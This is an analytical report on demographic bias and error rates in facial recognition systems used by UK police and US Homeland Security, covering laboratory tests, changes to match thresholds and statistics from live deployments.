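| FPIR, everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the error rates for Black women and Black men differed by a factor of about 25, so an audit that reported results by race and by sex separately would have missed who was most affected. The error rate also varied by age. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

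The ratios between Black and white people are much less certain than the rates for Black women. The standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, as happens when only one volunteer in a group has any false positives. One more white volunteer with false positives could have halved the ratio. The 9.9% rate for Black women is based on more cases, and its standard error of 2.6 percentage points suggests a true rate between about 5% and 15% for similar photos and a similar gallery.

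Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but made the rate of missed matches differ by ethnicity. The software then found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people who were in the gallery. The rate was lowest for Black men, at 83.0%, although they had few false positives at 0.80.

In this kind of search, a false positive harms somebody in the gallery, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the CCTV still. Because false matches occur mostly between people of the same demographic group, the National Physical Laboratory modelled searches at a threshold of 0.70 in which the probes followed the pattern of police arrests. Black women made up about 1% of the probes but 9% of the top-ranked false candidates, while white men made up 69% of the probes and 29% of the false candidates. With equal numbers of probes from each group, Black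 women's share of the false candidates rose to 37%. The laboratory pointed out that whom police search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm does.

Biometric Update reported Cognitec's reply in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The company had reached version 5.9, and said that upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. Even if that is right, the upgrades didn't help people whose photos police were searching with 5.5. A test of the supplier's newest algorithm, like the ones NIST runs, could have missed the problem.

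### Which threshold police used

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published with the test, acknowledged that at the setting police used, the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It did not name the setting, but it reported that at that setting the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the gallery. The laboratory measured a TPIR of 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so police were probably using 0.80 or lower.

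The table shows large gaps at every threshold in that range. At 0.75, 38.5% of searches for unlisted Black women returned a false match, compared with 3.2% for white women. "Limited" would be a fair description if police normally ran the software at 0.85 or above, where the gaps nearly vanish. A search can produce this kind of error only when the right person is missing from the database, but police cannot know in advance when that is, so this hardly limits the problem in practice.

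The laboratory's percentages are not the error rates of the real database, which is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery and has a different mix of people. If its photos follow the pattern of arrests in the laboratory's report, it holds roughly 13 million photos of white men and 190,000 of Black women, while the test had about 30,000 of each. Under the gallery formula, applied to Black women alone, the false positive rate would rise from 9.9% of searches with 30,000 photos to nearly half with 190,000. The rate for white men would grow by a far larger factor, from a level too low for the test to measure. The gap between the groups could therefore be much narrower on the real database than in the test, with many more errors for everyone. Measuring it would require test searches on the database itself.

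### The threshold police raised and then lowered

Police leaders knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, drew on internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the laboratory had found more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller.

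The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its order the following month. Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell the reporters which threshold was in use.

The laboratory's results suggest that losing true matches would cause a far smaller drop than three-quarters. On its photos, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered TPIR only from 99% to 92%. Real police images may be much worse, so that many correct matches score below the higher threshold and forces did lose useful leads. Or many of the lost matches may have been wrong, so that the change mostly spared officers from pursuing the wrong people. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and only a count of how many lost matches were correct could separate them.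 Until then, the forces' complaint shows that they received fewer names, not that they solved fewer crimes.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's use of the technology, asked whether it becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. The laboratory's figures suggest that the answer is no when the photos are good. Raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the overall FPIR from 2.7% to 0.2% and lowered the TPIR by 1.6 percentage points. The laboratory did not test blurred CCTV stills, for which the trade-off may be much less favourable.

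Home Office ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication that October. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She asked the Home Office to clarify the matter urgently.

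The association of elected police and crime commissioners (APCC) described "a concerning in-built bias". Liberty (2025) objected that police had kept expanding a system they knew was biased.

The Home Office replies that people catch the software's mistakes. It says that a trained user and then an investigating officer must look at every possible match, and that police must seek other evidence before acting on one. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database, according to Wilding and Boffey, though nobody knew how many people police had questioned by mistake. The laboratory tested the software without reviewers, so its results do not measure how many errors reviewers catch. The Court of Appeal had heard a version of the human-review argument in *Bridges*. It held that a human check did not satisfy the equality duty, and remarked that people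 make mistakes in identification too.

### Idemia's replacement

The Home Office had meanwhile bought another algorithm, from Idemia, for what it calls a new national facial matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a perfect result on the same photos. Every genuine match scored at least 3,981 and no stranger scored above 3,051, so with any threshold between those scores, the algorithm found everyone who was in the gallery and falsely matched no one. The result excludes comparisons between two identical twins among the volunteers, whose photos scored as high against each other as two photos of one person would.

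Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, FPIR was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The laboratory found significant variation by age, but not by sex and ethnicity. At 7,727, the software missed significantly more women than men, and significantly more Black and white people than Asian people. A Home Office spokesperson's claim that the algorithm had "no statistically significant bias" is therefore too broad. The ministry's written summary had correctly said that police could use the algorithm at settings with no significant variation.

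The perfect range may not hold in the national database, because CCTV stills will lower the scores of genuine matches and a larger gallery will raise the best stranger's score. Even if the searches were independent, finding no false positives in 3,914 of them shows only that the rate is probably below about 0.08%. In a gallery a hundred times larger, that upper limit rises to about 8% of searches. The actual rate at a threshold of 3,500 is probably far lower, because false positives in the test halved with roughly every 140-point increase in the threshold, but this reasoning holds only for photos as good as the laboratory's.

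In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational testing early in 2026. It is unclear whether the new algorithm has since replaced Cognitec's. Police inspectors still reported bias in the retrospective search algorithm in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). This suggests that the old software was still running during at least part of their inspection.

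### Corsight Apollo 4

The National Physical Laboratory returned to live cameras for its fourth test. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) evaluates a product from Corsight, which announced in 2022 that its false match rates were equal for Black and white men and women. The laboratory replayed the 2022 street video against the filler gallery. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, the software recognised volunteers on 89% of passes. The expected false alert rate was about 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000.

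Only three volunteers triggered false alerts at a threshold of 55: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. The laboratory called the system equitable at this setting because three cases were too few to produce a statistically significant difference between groups. At 50, ten volunteers triggered false alerts, and the differences became significant. Black women had the highest rate, 2.67% against the full gallery, and no white volunteer triggered a false alert. At 40, the rates were 10.24% for Black women and 0.30% for white people. The test of NEC's algorithm had produced similar results, with a clear gap at lower thresholds but too few errors to measure one at the threshold police use.

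This report also used a numerical limit to judge whether a difference between groups mattered in practice. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests that a live system should give false alerts for no more than 1 in 1,000 passers-by in most situations. When a difference was significant, the laboratory checked whether the false alert rate for the worst-affected group stayed within that limit. The table shows the expected rates for Black women and the resulting verdicts.

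| Threshold | Watchlist of 18,000 | Watchlist of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.267%, not equitable | 0.027%, equitable |
| 45 | 0.502%, not equitable | 0.051%, equitable |
| 40 | 1.024%, not equitable | 0.103%, not equitable |

A numerical limit is better than a significance test alone because it protects the worst-off group and gives police something to check before a deployment. But it limits how often errors happen, not how unequally they are distributed. At a threshold of 50, the software confuses the same people whichever watchlist police load, and Black women account for the same disproportionate share of false alerts. The system passes with the smaller watchlist because it produces fewer false alerts overall. Some of the verdicts are also less certain than they look. The failing rate of 0.103% has a standard error of 0.023 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below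 the limit.

Conditions at each deployment affected how often the software recognised people on the watchlist. At a threshold of 55, it recognised Black men most often, on 94% of passes, and white men least often, on 86%, but the differences by sex and ethnicity were not significant. The rate varied significantly between deployments, from 84% to 93%. More of the Black volunteers had attended on the day with the best results, which may explain some of their advantage.

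Essex Police paused its live face recognition deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The force did so before the ICO arrived to audit it, and the regulator was still working with it on the risks in March 2026.

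## Trials with volunteers at the US Department of Homeland Security

The National Physical Laboratory tests every live system on the same street video, so the cameras and lighting are the same for each. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also varies the cameras. At its Maryland Test Facility in Upper Marlboro, near Washington, it runs scenario evaluations, in which volunteers pass through a mock checkpoint. Within DHS, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses face recognition on travellers at ports of entry, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses it at airport security.

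NIST's tests mainly measure the matcher, the software that compares faces. Testers at a mock checkpoint can also count the people the camera or face detector missed, and can trace each failure to the step that caused it.

### The Biometric Technology Rallies

DHS tests companies' products side by side at its Biometric Technology Rallies. The 2020 rally, the third, tested systems on volunteers with and without face masks, against a standard of 95% matching success in every racial group. Without masks, one-third of the systems met the standard, according to Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races*. With masks, even the best systems fell short of it for Black volunteers. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks* reported that one system matched 96% of masked faces overall, so an overall average would have hidden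 the shortfall for Black volunteers.

The products' performance varied widely. The worst system matched only 11% of bare faces and 4% of masked ones. Much of the loss came before matching, because cameras failed to capture an image in 6% of attempts on bare faces and 14% on masked ones.

The 2022 rally could separate the camera's errors from the matching algorithm's. Over 11 days in an airport-like setting, DHS tested four camera systems with ten matching algorithms, for 40 combinations, according to Federal News Network's *DHS S&T concludes facial recognition can work for small groups*. If one camera does badly with all ten algorithms, the camera is probably at fault, and the same reasoning applies to an algorithm that does badly with all four cameras.

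Image capture caused most of the errors in 36 of the 40 combinations of camera and matcher, while few matchers scored below 99%, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching*. The matchers showed modest differences between demographic groups, and image capture added larger ones. The lowest success rate, 91.4%, was for Black volunteers who walked through in groups of four, and volunteers with darker skin had a similar rate. That rate would result if the system failed to get a usable photo of about 8% of those volunteers and the matcher recognised 99% of the rest.

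Arun Vemury, who led the DHS biometrics centre, said the aim was to help people make better purchasing decisions. Buyers can learn from the rallies that the camera deserves as much attention as the algorithm, but not which camera to buy, because DHS publishes the results under aliases, whereas NIST names every company. An agency that wants to know more about a vendor can ask DHS, which forwards the request to the company, according to Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023). Companies that do well often announce their own results, so the public tends to learn which companies scored well but not which scored badly.

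### Skin tone, lighting and resemblance

In *Demographic effects in facial recognition and their dependence on image acquisition* (2019), Cook, Howard and colleagues looked more closely at the camera's role. They used skin reflectance, which measures how much light the skin reflects and is lower for darker skin. It can show differences that racial labels miss, since people who report the same race can have very different skin tones.

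According to the summary in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), a commercial matcher compared photos from eleven image-capture kiosks. People with darker skin took longer to get through, and their photos received lower similarity scores when compared with other photos of the same person. The delay matters because an error rate that counts only final outcomes doesn't include a person who needs three attempts to match.

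The result identifies a likely source of unequal false non-matches, but a lower similarity score causes an error only if it falls below the gate's threshold. The number of people a gate would turn away therefore also depends on that threshold.

It is also not settled whether skin tone itself causes the errors. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* describes an experiment suggesting that darker skin was not the main cause of lower accuracy for African Americans. It also describes other results in which accuracy was worse for darker skin tones but improved again for the darkest. If skin tone alone caused the errors, accuracy should have been lowest for people with the darkest skin.

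False matches need a different explanation. Vemury and colleagues studied them in a 2019 conference paper, which *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) cites. The 2019 paper's title distinguishes "broad" from "specific" demographic homogeneity. Broad homogeneity concerns the effect of two strangers sharing a sex, race and age group, whichever group that is. Specific homogeneity concerns whether strangers within one group, such as older white men, are easier to confuse than strangers within another.

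The broad effect probably arises because developers train the software to use any feature that helps tell people apart, including features that vary with sex and ancestry. Two young women of East Asian descent will share many of those features, so their templates will be closer together than those of two people picked at random. An algorithm could treat every group equally and still confuse people mostly with others of their own sex and race.

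Better photography might reduce some false matches too. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) measured the brightness of facial skin in photos from an operational setting, on a scale from 0 to 255. The false match rate was higher for pairs of photos in which both faces were very dark or very bright than for pairs of medium brightness, and it was lower for pairs that differed strongly in brightness. The paper proposes adjusting the lighting for each person until the skin falls between 160 and 205. Among the photos it studied, 62% of white men's and 59% of white women's were in that range, but only 24% of Black men's and 28% of Black women's.

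This somewhat contradicts NIST's view that image faults contribute little to false positives. But brightness and race are strongly correlated in such a collection, so a pair of dark images is also more likely to show two people of the same race, who are easier to confuse regardless of brightness. Photographing the same people under several kinds of lighting would separate the effects of brightness and race, and a facility like the one in Maryland is well suited to this.

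### The results of January 2025

On 17 January 2025, DHS published results for systems that its agencies use. It had identified 14 uses of face recognition and face capture and reported on eight of them, according to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition*. The Maryland facility tested the most significant ones, and the review also drew on operational statistics and third-party tests.

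DHS's main finding was that fully operational systems worked more than 99% of the time on average. TSA's airport ID checker, called CAT-2, photographs a traveller and compares the picture with the one on their identity document. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reported that in tests with more than 1,600 volunteers in 2023 and 2024, image capture and matching both succeeded more than 99% of the time. The whole check took 23 seconds on average and less than 30 for every demographic group.

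The ID checker's matching rate was 98% for Black volunteers and above 99% for white volunteers. Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems* described its performance as uniform across groups, which is nearly right. The table shows this gap alongside the others, with figures from MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

| System | Step | Lower success rate | Higher success rate |
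|---|---|---|---|
| TSA's airport ID checker | Matching | 98%, Black volunteers | Over 99%, white volunteers |
| CBP systems | Matching | 98%, darker skin | Over 99%, lighter skin |
| CBP's Global Entry portals | Matching | 97%, ages 18 to 30 | Over 99%, other ages |
| TSA's PreCheck prototype | Face detection | 88%, lowest group | 97%, highest group |

DHS acknowledged that it had designed the tests to reliably detect only differences of 5% or more, so it could not say whether the gaps of up to 3% in CBP's systems were real. The gap in TSA's ID checker is also below 5%. "Uniform" therefore means that the test found no large difference.

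The trials had too few volunteers to reliably detect small differences between groups. If the true success rates were 99% for one group and 98% for another, DHS would need roughly 2,300 volunteers in each group, more than took part altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. About 210 in each group would be enough to detect a gap between 99% and 94%.

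If the one-point gap is real, the system fails twice as many people in one group as in the other. At an airport the consequences are mild, because a TSA officer sorts out any matching problem. The gap would matter more where officers treated a failed match as a sign of fraud.

The largest failure was in a pilot system for PreCheck, TSA's faster lane for travellers it has vetted in advance. Matching again succeeded more than 99% of the time. The failure was in an earlier step, where software checks whether a photo contains a face before sending it to the matcher. This software worked 93% of the time overall and between 88% and 97% depending on the demographic group. It worked less often for people with darker skin, and its performance also varied by gender and age.

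This system would have done extremely well in a test of the matcher alone. TSA quickly added a manual photo step, which takes two or three seconds. DHS said it was evaluating new detection algorithms and planned to test and introduce them later in 2025. The manual step removes most of the harm but not the inequality, since people in the worst-served group would need it about four times as often as people in the best-served group. DHS's 99% average excludes this prototype because it covers only fully operational systems.

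These percentages also don't measure how often the system accepts impostors, because the only error it can make with a volunteer who presents her own document is to reject her. Testers can measure these false matches by comparing volunteers with each other, but checking the rate of 1 in 33,000 that NIST uses in its 1:1 table would take at least 450 people from each group. NIST found its largest demographic differences in false matches, so DHS's success rates complement NIST's results but cannot replace them.

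Volunteers also know they are in a test, and they generally follow instructions. This resembles an ID check fairly well, because most travellers want to get through quickly, but it is a poorer guide to a crowded terminal where people are tired or managing children. TSA officials told Nextgov in January 2024 that they also ran limited field tests, whose data the DHS Science and Technology Directorate analysed.

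The DHS directorate that runs the Maryland facility belongs to the same department as the agencies whose systems it tests. To its credit, it published an embarrassing result. But DHS decided which eight uses to report, and its former chief information officer, Eric Hysen, called the problems "minor issues". Earlier that month, Republican leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee had asked Congress's auditors to review TSA's use of face recognition.

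### The directive behind the tests

DHS carried out the review because its Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023, required tests of all its face recognition and face capture systems for bias and accuracy. The directive also set up a process for approving new systems and barred officers from using a face match as the only basis for civil enforcement. Hysen called these the strictest requirements of any federal agency.

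DHS removed the directive from its website soon after 14 February 2025, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. DHS called this routine website maintenance and said that policy had not changed. In May 2025, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that DHS had not clarified whether the directive still applied, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said it was unclear whether DHS had any policy in effect.

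Later evidence suggests that DHS has removed at least some of the limits. In February 2026 WIRED reported on records of how DHS approved Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration officers use to scan people's faces in the street. According to the summary in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, DHS approved the app after dismantling its centralised privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition. DHS has not publicly reconciled this with its statement that policy had not changed, so the directive may remain official policy but have little practical effect.

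The 99% success rate in Maryland is weak evidence of how well the app works in the field, because it came from willing volunteers at a checkpoint. Officers using the app do not give people a chance to decline the scan, and they take the photos outdoors, at varying angles and in varying light.

The Maryland facility is still operating. In January 2026, DHS released its researchers' study of OFIQ, a free tool that rates the quality of face photos. The researchers found the tool of little use for the department's purposes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*. It is unclear whether DHS has repeated its demographic tests since 2024 or whether TSA ever replaced the PreCheck face detector.

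## Error rates recorded during live police deployments

Unlike the Maryland testers, who know every volunteer's identity, police who use live facial recognition (LFR) cameras on a shopping street don't know who most passers-by are. Officers can therefore count errors only among the few people the system flags.

### Per face or per alert

In early 2020 the Metropolitan Police set up face recognition cameras at Oxford Circus in central London. The cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight alerts, only one of them correct, according to The Verge Today's *London’s Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people’s faces without their consent last week*. The seven false alerts made up 87.5% of all alerts and 0.08% of the faces scanned.

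Suppose the cameras scan S faces and produce F false alerts and C correct ones. The false alert rate is F/S per face and F/(F + C) per alert. The rate per alert is larger by a factor of S/(F + C), the number of faces scanned for each alert, which was 1,075 at Oxford Circus. This factor depends on how rare alerts are, not on how accurate the system is.

The rate per face is close to the false positive identification rate (FPIR), because hardly anyone who walks past is on the watchlist. A passer-by can use it to judge the risk of being flagged by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, which depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past.

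A British Transport Police trial at London railway stations shows how much the share of alerts that are false can differ from the rate of false alerts per face scanned. By June 2026 the force had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology. All of the alerts were therefore false, but the rate per face was about 0.0003%, the same rate that the Met advertises as exceptionally low. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by late September the trial had scanned over 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, with still one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

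The table lists these results alongside the forces' own totals from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* and the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Per face | Per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | About 1,800 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.56% |
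| London stations, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

The figure of 1,800 alerts for the Met is an estimate. South West Londoner reports that 0.56% of the force's alerts were false in 2025, and dividing the ten false alerts by that rate gives about 1,800.

### The Essex study of the Met's trials

The dispute over which denominator to use for error rates predates all of these figures. The Met ran ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019. Two University of Essex academics, funded by an outside research grant, observed the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. They sat in the control rooms, attended the briefings and talked to the officers on the street. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) follows 42 alerts from the control room to the street.

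| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible and took no action | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was not the one on the watchlist | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was the one on the watchlist | 8 |

The error rate for these 42 alerts depends on how errors are counted. Officers verified eight of the alerts (19%) as correct. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 (64%) were the wrong person. An earlier evaluation of South Wales Police's trials counted an alert as false when the operator rejected it. By that method, the Met's error rate would be 16 out of 42, or 38%.

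Newspapers used a fourth figure: Davies (2019), in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, reported that 81% of the people flagged were innocent. That figure counts as false all 34 alerts that nobody confirmed were correct. Fussey and Murray had warned against that reading, because nobody checked the identity of 20 of those people. Their study shows that between 33% and 81% of the alerts were false. The true rate is probably near the top of that range, because if the officers were right about the 16 matches they rejected, at least 30 of the 42 alerts (71%) were false.

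Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the Met attacked the findings when they appeared. The Met had earlier received a draft and declined its right of reply. Fussey and Murray set out the rival method, which divides false alerts by all the faces scanned, and the Met now uses it for its own headline rate. If the cameras had scanned 40,000 faces over the six deployments, for example, even 34 false alerts would give a rate below 0.1%. That rate is a fair measure of the software, but it doesn't answer the finding about stops, because police stopped 14 people in error regardless of how many faces were scanned.

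Fussey and Murray also list each alert's similarity score, and these scores may help explain why later results look so much better. The Met had set the threshold at 0.55, on the manufacturer's advice. In the two Soho deployments and the first one in Romford, the five verified matches scored 0.56, 0.61, 0.63, 0.68 and 0.69. The other 17 alerts in the analysis all scored below 0.60. A threshold of 0.60 would have left four alerts, all of them correct, but missed one verified match.

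The Met's current threshold is at least 0.6 and typically 0.64, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The force has since moved to a newer version of the software, so the scores may not be directly comparable. But the higher threshold probably explains a good part of the fall in false alerts. It may also cause the system to miss more correct matches, since at 0.64 only two of those five would have produced an alert.

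Arrest totals are a poor substitute for a count of correct matches. At Romford the system correctly recognised someone on the watchlist, but the list was out of date; the courts had already dealt with the person's case, and no arrest followed. In Soho the system mistook a passer-by for somebody else, but officers arrested the passer-by anyway because that person turned out to be wanted for an offence that would not have put them on the watchlist.

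### The people the cameras miss

The Home Office's log for the ferry port of Holyhead, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), shows that a force can record the size of the watchlist, the threshold, and the numbers of faces detected, alerts and incorrect alerts. It has no column for ethnicity, or for people the system missed, since they trigger no alert. That month the system detected 7,512 faces and produced two alerts, both correct.

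Six of the log's eight entries for the month have no alerts. Those entries would look the same whether nobody on the watchlist took the ferry or the camera missed several people who did. The absence of false alerts among 7,512 faces shows only that the false alert rate is probably below 1 in 2,500.

Police can measure misses as the National Physical Laboratory did, by sending people whose identities they know through the crowd. The Met did something like this during its own trials, loading a "blue list" of police officers, technical staff and others involved alongside the operational watchlist. It used the list to monitor the system and also tried to use it to assess bias.

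The method is limited because staff can supply a recent, clear photo, whereas a wanted person's custody photo may be years old, and a person who hopes not to be recognised may look down. There are also usually too few staff to give a separate rate for each ethnic group. Nobody knows what share of people on the operational watchlist the system recognises when they pass a police camera, or whether that share is equal across groups.

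### The Met's figures for 2025 and 2026

The Met's annual report of October 2025 covers the twelve months to September. Cameras scanned more than three million faces, and the deployments led to 962 arrests. Ten people triggered false alerts. Officers spoke to six of them for under five minutes each and didn't stop the other four. None was arrested as a result.

BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten were Black. The Met replied that this figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called it "disturbing". She also said that most people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The 962 arrests are just over half of the estimated 1,800 alerts, but her statement could still be true if some of those arrested were on the watchlist for another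 reason, as was a sex offender whom officers stopped and then found in breach of a court order.

The figures for 2026 are less complete. After winning a court case over its policy, the Met put the number of false alerts "last year" at 12, again from more than three million faces. This probably differs from the earlier figure of ten because it covers the calendar year. In Croydon, south London, the force ran a pilot with cameras fixed to lampposts from October 2025 to March 2026. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert in 470,000 faces, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests.

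Scanning has also sped up. *England*, by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, reports 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026, a pace of about five million a year. It also reports 44 arrests in those months, which is hard to reconcile with the total from Croydon alone. Statewatch noted that the Metropolitan Police had not released its full evaluation of the Croydon pilot. The force told Statewatch that its next annual report would cover the project and appear around October 2026. In mid-November, the force still listed the 2025 report as its latest. None of these 2026 figures includes the ethnicity of the people falsely flagged.

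### What ten false alerts can show

Eight out of ten is 80%, but with so few cases chance could have moved the figure a long way. The exact 95% interval for Black people's share of false alerts runs from 44% to 97%. If the long-run share were 44%, a sample of ten would still include eight or more Black people one time in forty. Getting eight or fewer would be about equally rare if the share were 97%.

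That interval describes who received the false alerts. To say whether the system errs more often for Black people, one also has to know how many Black people it scanned. If they made up a fraction q of the faces, their false alert rate relative to everyone else's is

(8/q) ÷ (2/(1 − q)) = 4(1 − q)/q

| Black share of faces scanned | Black people's false alert rate relative to everyone else's | 95% interval |
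|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 times | 3 to 155 |
| 40% | 6 times | 1.2 to 58 |
| 60% | 2.7 times | 0.5 to 26 |
| 80% | Equal | 0.2 to 10 |

The same ten alerts are compatible with a large disparity or with none, which weakens the Met's position as well as its critics'. On this test, the imbalance is statistically insignificant only if at least 44% of the people scanned were Black, and no London borough had a Black population that large at the 2021 census. People on a shopping street are not a sample of the borough's residents, so the share of Black people among those scanned could be higher than the census suggests. The force's public summary doesn't give that share, so outsiders cannot check its claim that the imbalance is "not statistically significant".

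The calculation also treats the ten alerts as independent, which they may not be if several came from one deployment or one chance resemblance. A difference in rates could also come from a watchlist with many Black people on it rather than from the algorithm. Still, the laboratory found a significant gap at lower thresholds, which makes it plausible that the software contributes.

The Met would need about 60 false alerts to narrow the interval to roughly ten percentage points either side of 80%. At ten a year, that would take six years, and the Met would probably have replaced the software by then. Estimating the demographic make-up of the crowd would help sooner. The Met deletes the biometric data of people who trigger no alert, which protects their privacy but means nobody can later work out who they were. An observer could instead make the estimate from a sample of passers-by on the day,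 without storing any faces.

### The Western Australian trial

Western Australia's police ran their trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. Reports in October gave interim totals of 905,117 faces scanned and eight incorrect alerts. RTRFM's *WA Facial Recognition Trial Raises Ethical Questions* (2026) reported 209 alerts and 79 arrests. By the end of the trial, the cameras had scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect, and police had made 122 arrests.

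One of the last 83 alerts was incorrect, compared with eight of the first 209. This is weak evidence that practice improved, because if the nine incorrect alerts had been spread randomly across all the faces scanned, the final period would have had one or none about 13% of the time.

Western Australia's police gave the error rate as 0.00065%, "reflecting a high level of system accuracy". Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation. Per alert, the rate was 3.1%, more than five times the Met's. That comparison favours the Met because its system produced more alerts per face, roughly one in 1,700 compared with one in 4,700 in Western Australia. Per face, Western Australia's error rate was only about twice the Met's, and with nine errors in Western Australia and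 ten in London, chance could account for the difference.

Alert rates within the trial also varied with the crowd. At the Perth Royal Show, an annual fair, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, or about one per 15,000 faces, compared with about one per 4,200 elsewhere. Because so few people on the watchlist walked past at the show, even a couple of false alerts would have made the share of alerts that were false look high.

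The commissioner, Col Blanch, said that each of the nine false alerts led police to interact with the person flagged, but that none led to an arrest or a complaint. The published totals are not broken down by ethnicity. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), a face recognition vendor's article that relies on Yahoo News Australia, police linked the first eight errors to darker skin tones, poor lighting and low-quality reference photos. If that is accurate, the force looked at who was affected and could publish the numbers. Eight cases would be too few to establish a disparity, for the same reason as in London, but outsiders could combine them with other forces' results.

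The force defends its system partly by citing tests done elsewhere by NIST and the National Physical Laboratory, which it says found minimal demographic variation in controlled environments. It calls its own threshold "conservative" but does not state it, so outsiders cannot tell which of the laboratory results apply to the Western Australian cameras.

### Who gets scanned

With operator-initiated facial recognition (OIFR), officers choose whom to check with a phone, and accuracy tests don't measure how often they choose people from each demographic group. In 2025 South Wales Police used OIFR on 257 adults and 14 children, including two children under ten. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of those selected but about 7% of the area's population. Big Brother Watch obtained the figures under freedom of information law and the Guardian published them, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police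 Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026).

Relative to population, a person from an ethnic minority was about four times as likely as a white person to be chosen. The 271 checks are enough to rule out chance, since the 95% interval for the 24% runs from about 19% to 29%. The Met's ten false alerts were too few to do so.

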